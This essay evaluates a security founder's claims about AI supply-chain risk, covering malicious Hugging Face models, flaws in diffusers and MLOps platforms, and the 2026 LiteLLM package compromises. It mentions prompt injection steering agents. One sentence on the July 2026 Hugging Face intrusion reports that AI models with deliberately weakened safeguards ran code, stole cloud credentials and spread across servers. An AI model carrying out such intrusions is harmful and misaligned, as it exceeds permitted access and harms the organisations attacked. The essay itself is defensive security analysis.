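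This is a reasonable complaint, but it can count against Noma. A company that wants fewer vendors would do better to add AI features to a platform it already has than to buy from a start-up. Noma's single platform reduces the number of AI security tools a company buys, but it still adds a vendor. To justify that addition, Noma has to be clearly better at securing AI, and a funding announcement or a vendor's podcast is not enough to establish whether it is.

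Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. Google sells cloud services and agreed in March 2025 to buy Wiz for $32 billion. Chainguard ends its list of remedies by recommending its own product, and HiddenLayer, which helped to launch the signing library, competes with Noma. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of industry practitioners, is a better source. The practitioners all agreed that the supply chain of large language models deserved first-class attention, and one called verifying who had published a model an open problem. The report supports Braun's view that the supply chain needs protection, but does not support his view of who should sell it.

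### AI agents and Noma's change of message

An AI agent can do harm even if nobody has tampered with its model, because someone can give it the wrong instructions. This casts doubt on an assumption both sides have shared so far, that the supply chain deserves the attention.

Braun said on Data Driven in January 2025 that he expected agents to lead to the first very big breaches involving language models. A chatbot can only promise a customer a car for one dollar, he said, but an agent could place the order and send the car. It might also transfer money or reveal other customers' data. He thought the attacks would start in much the same places as before but do far more damage, and that fear of this would slow adoption.

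He named prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attacks on a running model, as the starting points. He did not mention notebooks or downloaded models. By his own forecast, then, the worst breaches would start with attacks covered by the part of his product least related to the supply chain.

He also admitted that business use of generative AI was "not that high yet" and that most use came from consumers. Supply-chain security made more sense as a priority then, when a company's AI was often a fraud or forecasting model that its own staff had trained.

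Six months later he was emphasising agents. When Noma announced a $100 million funding round on 31 July 2025, bringing its total funding to $132 million, Braun said that "AI agent adoption is exploding within our customer base," as quoted in Kovacs's *Noma Security Raises $100 Million for AI Security Platform*. This is compatible with his earlier statement, since Noma's customers were a few dozen organisations that had chosen to buy AI security. CTech's *Noma Security raises $100 million to defend against AI agent vulnerabilities* cited a UBS survey in which 53% of organisations planned to adopt agents by 2026.

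Braun also called Noma the "only" security vendor with an end-to-end platform "purpose-built" for the risks of agents. Palo Alto completed its purchase of Protect AI the same month, so the claim depends heavily on what counts as "purpose-built".

Noma's product had changed less than its message. SiliconANGLE's *AI security startup Noma Security closes $100M funding round* (2025) reported that the product still looked for poisoned datasets, malicious models and vulnerable open-source components. New features mapped the systems each agent could reach and flagged agents with access to more data than they needed.

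By September 2026, Noma Security was calling itself an "enterprise AI and agent security platform" in *Noma Named a Market Shaper in Gartner® Emerging Market Quadrant* (2026). CTech's company profile *Noma*, from when the company had about 150 employees, says it protects agents in the cloud, agents that business staff build with little programming, and AI on employees' own computers. The underlying argument is that a running model's behaviour, rather than code, now determines what an agent will do, and that nobody can patch this like an ordinary bug. Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, says in the same article that an attacker may not need a password, only "influence over something your trusted agent will consume".

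Arguably, this extends the founding argument. Posture management still comes first among the four parts of the platform, and a company has to find its agents before it can control them, just as it had to find its models. Agents also have suppliers. People extend them with skills (packaged instructions), plugins, and MCP servers (programs that connect a model to outside tools and data). Strangers write many of these, just as strangers make the models on Hugging Face. According to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, AIR Security, a start-up that launched in September 2026, checks all three for malicious instructions and supply-chain risks.

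But Noma no longer emphasizes the parts that Braun started with. In 2024 the supply chain was one of its three products. The four parts in the CTech profile are posture management, attack testing, detection and response, and access control. The profile's description of the company does not mention notebooks, training data or pipelines. Noma may well still scan them, but a customer who trains no models would have little reason to ask for that.

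The shift to agents does not settle the argument with Google either. Chaudhuri and colleagues explicitly exclude the quality of a model's behaviour from their paper, so their case for extending old methods does not cover an agent that follows a malicious email. Yet Noma's own remedy includes access control, and giving a program no more access than it needs is one of the oldest rules in security.

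## What attacks and research up to 2026 show

The evidence on AI supply-chain attacks includes thefts that hurt real companies and demonstrations by researchers that an attack would work. Only the thefts show that criminals find these routes worth using. Even a theft doesn't prove that a company needs Braun's remedies, because ordinary security tools might have caught it, or an AI inventory might have made no difference.

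### Braun's own examples

The PyTorch compromise is the best documented of Braun's examples, though he described it loosely. In January 2025 he called it recent, when it was two years old, and said an attacker had put code into a version of PyTorch. PyTorch (2022) reported that someone had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, under the same name as a PyTorch component called torchtriton. Python's installer gives the public index priority, so it downloaded the malicious package instead of the real one. This affected people who installed the "nightly" test version of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022, but not users of the stable releases.

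The fake package collected login keys, system settings and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. Its code ran only when a program loaded it, which PyTorch did not do by default, so there were probably fewer victims than installations. Wiz (2022) recorded that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but even if so, private files had already left people's machines. Braun said he had seen "firsthand" that the attack compromised many organisations, but he named none, and Noma did not exist until the following year.

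Ordinary security tools can deal with this kind of attack. A company could have set its internal mirror to take torchtriton only from PyTorch's own index, and a dependency scanner could have flagged the package once PyTorch published its notice. A list of models would not have included torchtriton. But Braun's complaint about notebooks does apply. PyTorch gave users a command for checking whether a machine had the malicious package, but a company had to know which machines to check. If a data scientist had installed the package from a notebook cell, there might have been no record of it.

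Braun's other two examples are much harder to check because he gave no model names, file hashes or victims for either. He told Data Driven that Noma had detected "almost" 100 backdoored or malicious models on Hugging Face, and he described the altered Llama model that sent its inputs and outputs to an attacker. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) supports the general point that attackers use the site. It reported that researchers at JFrog, which sells software supply-chain tools, had seen malicious models there that targeted data scientists. The figure of 100 is plausible but hard to interpret without knowing what Noma counted, since researchers also upload harmless models to test the site's defences.

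The Llama example would be more serious if, as Braun implied, organisations were running the model with real customer data. The added lines were program code, so an ordinary code scanner could have read them, but somebody would first have had to point it at a downloaded model, which Braun says companies do not do. A network monitor might have detected the traffic. An inventory would have been useful only after Noma's researchers found the problem, when users needed to know whether they had the affected version.

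### Malicious models and the software that loads them

The two malicious models that ReversingLabs found in 2025 are better documented. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, both were pickle files that would give an attacker remote control of the computer that opened them. Their maker had compressed them in an unusual way and damaged the data after the malicious part to make them hard for scanners to read. Hugging Face's Picklescan apparently did not even recognise that the one heise online described was a pickle file.

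The models looked like a test of the method. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them because of the compression, so an ordinary user would probably have seen an error message and given up. Heise online's account gives no indication that they harmed anyone.

The finding supports Braun's view that models need specialised inspection, but it also shows how unreliable that inspection can be. Hugging Face's results page showed that ClamAV, a conventional antivirus program, and a scanner from Noma's rival Protect AI had also found no problem. Picklescan relies on a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions missing from it that could run code. Trail of Bits' scanner avoids that particular weakness by using a list of approved functions instead. An AI inventory would not have exposed the two models, though it could have shown who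 had downloaded them.

Replacing pickle would not remove the danger, because the software that loads a model can have flaws of its own. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) of the security company Zafran describe several in diffusers, a Hugging Face library that people download about seven million times a month to work with image, video and audio models. Some models come with custom code, which diffusers is supposed to refuse to run unless the user agrees. Zaban and Shani found that the library checked for custom code at one stage and loaded it at another, so any code that the check missed and the loading stage picked up ran without permission.

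One of the flaws required an attacker to change a model's files in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the download. No one could time that for a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular model could keep making and reversing the change until someone downloaded the model at the right moment. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models.

These were demonstrations, and Zaban and Shani reported no attacks that used them. Zafran told Hugging Face about two of the flaws on 19 March 2026, and version 0.38.0, released on 30 April, fixed the problems in diffusers. The flaws are listed in the public vulnerability database, so an ordinary dependency scanner can now find an outdated copy of the library. A company needs an SBOM more than an AI-BOM for this, because the fault was in a code package. An AI-BOM that recorded the exact revision of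 each model would help the company work out what the outdated copy had loaded.

A real intrusion in July 2026 fits Braun's argument better. By Hugging Face's account, which Zaban and Shani summarise, a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing pipeline. The intruder ran code on one machine, collected cloud credentials and spread to several groups of servers inside the company. OpenAI has since said that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were responsible, and that it had deliberately weakened their safeguards for an evaluation.

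A tool that checks code packages against a list of known flaws would not normally have examined that dataset. JFrog had pointed out the general danger two years earlier, when it showed that Hugging Face's library for loading datasets would, by default, run a script that came with the data. JFrog also said this was very rare in dataset software compared with model software. A better inventory would have done little for Hugging Face, which already knew it was processing files from strangers. More strictly isolating the machine that opened the file and giving it access to fewer credentials would have limited the damage, and both are long-established security measures.

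### Notebooks and MLOps platforms

Noma's best-documented contribution in these cases is its discovery of a flaw in Lightning AI Studio, an online platform for building AI systems. CyberScoop's *Vulnerability in popular AI developer could ‘shut down essentially everything you own’* reported that Noma found the flaw on 14 October 2024 and contacted Lightning AI the same day. Lightning AI had fixed it by 25 October, six days before Noma launched publicly. An attacker could have made a link that ran commands with full administrator rights in the workspace of a user who opened it. According to The Hacker News, the attacker needed only the user's profile name and workspace name, which were available in a public gallery.

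Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Lightning AI said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, and that its review had confirmed there was no unauthorised access before the fix. The flaw was a serious but conventional mistake in a website that hosted AI work, and Lightning AI could have found it with ordinary web security testing. Customers could not scan the code because it was not theirs, and they could not have learned of the flaw from a vulnerability database because Noma never requested an entry. A customer with a record of its AI platforms would at least have known that the news concerned it, and which cloud accounts could be reached from the workspace.

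In 2024, JFrog's researchers studied six popular open-source MLOps platforms and disclosed more than 20 flaws in machine-learning products. The most useful part of their research for judging Braun's case is the distinction between mistakes in a program and dangers that are part of its design. Ordinary scanners can look for mistakes because each one gets a public identifier and a patch, but design dangers get neither, so users may not know about them.

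Pickle files can run code when loaded, and JFrog found that the same was true of most model formats then in use, including an older format from the Keras library. Jupyter notebooks are also dangerous because they display web content produced by the code they run, and script in that content can create and run new code in the notebook. JFrog used this to gain full control of the machine through a flaw in MLflow, a popular tool for managing models. The flaw would have been much less serious in a program that only displayed a web page.

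JFrog also found that anyone with network access to Seldon Core, MLRun or Metaflow could run code on them in their default configuration, because the platforms' developers expected customers to add a login system. The results are two years old, and the defaults may have changed. These findings support Braun's claim that people leave such tools badly configured, but JFrog demonstrated the attacks itself and did not measure how often criminals used them.

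In April 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in the notebook program Marimo within ten hours of its disclosure. A company can install an update that quickly only if it already knows where it runs the program.

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call more than 100 language models through a single interface. Such a gateway holds a company's keys for its AI services. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reported that Wiz found 3,074 gateways exposed to the internet, 294 of which accepted an example password as the administrator's key. This finding is good evidence for posture management but weaker evidence for a specialised product, because security teams have long tested other systems for default passwords.

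### The forecast of an AI SolarWinds

LiteLLM is also central to judging Braun's forecast that AI would have its own SolarWinds or Log4Shell. A fair match would involve one shared component, many victims and serious harm. It would also have to come after he made the forecast in October 2024, which rules out PyTorch.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said the versions were available for about 40 minutes and searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM believed the attack had started with Trivy, a free security scanner that it ran in its build system. A criminal group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system installed the bad version automatically, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).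 The attackers could then publish under LiteLLM's name.

The number of victims is uncertain. In August, the security company CloudSEK (2026) identified more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines as "potentially impacted". SC Media noted CloudSEK's caution that it had reconstructed these figures and that they needed independent verification. Some reports dropped the caution. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* said attackers had stolen credentials from all the organisations, among them Cisco, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group. It also reported stronger evidence that the danger was real. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found they still worked.

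At least one company, Mercor, suffered serious harm. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the start-up, which is valued at $10 billion and hires experts to help train AI models, had confirmed a major data breach. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of firms affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people. It also reported that the breach may have exposed how leading developers train their models.

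LiteLLM was compromised a second time in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to May, when an employee accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company quickly noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to reach a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. Eleven days later, the attacker sent out a malicious version through LiteLLM's own release system.

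That system normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule the same week to release fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release with one engineer's stolen token and approve it with another's. Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cited Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads of the release. One company's automated systems can download a package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many victims there were. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release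 by 26 October.

The table compares these two attacks with the other candidates from 2026.

| Event | Shared component | Known victims | Harm | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in diffusers | Yes | None reported by Zaban and Shani | None reported | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Yes | Hugging Face | Stolen credentials | No, too few victims |
| LiteLLM, March | Yes | Mercor, and possibly more than 2,500 others | Major data breach and stolen credentials | Yes |
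| LiteLLM, October | Yes | None publicly confirmed by 26 October | Criminals tested stolen credentials | Not on the public evidence |

Braun's forecast therefore came true in March 2026, about 17 months after he made it. The LiteLLM attack fits his own use of the term "AI supply-chain attack", since he applies it to the PyTorch compromise, which was also a package attack. This holds even if LiteLLM is an ordinary code package and the same attack would have worked on software unrelated to AI. The forecast was fairly safe, though, because criminals were already attacking popular packages and AI companies were bound to depend on some of them.

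The March attack supports the rest of his case much less. Scanning models or tracing training data would not have stopped it, and a list of models would not have included LiteLLM. An ordinary precaution protected some users. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, specified exact versions of its packages, so it never fetched the malicious ones. The October attack got around this precaution because the attacker also published malicious Docker images.

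An inventory of software would have helped with the cleanup in both cases. Many people had LiteLLM without choosing it, because other AI tools install it automatically. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts that searched a company's build logs for the bad versions. The logs were necessary because a build machine may exist for only a few minutes, so a list of what a company is running today would miss it. The company then had to replace every secret the machine could reach, and Beaumont's tests suggest that some companies had not finished months later.

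An attack closer to the one Braun warned about would use a popular model or dataset to reach the companies that download it. The July intruder got inside Hugging Face, which distributes many of them, but the company found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.
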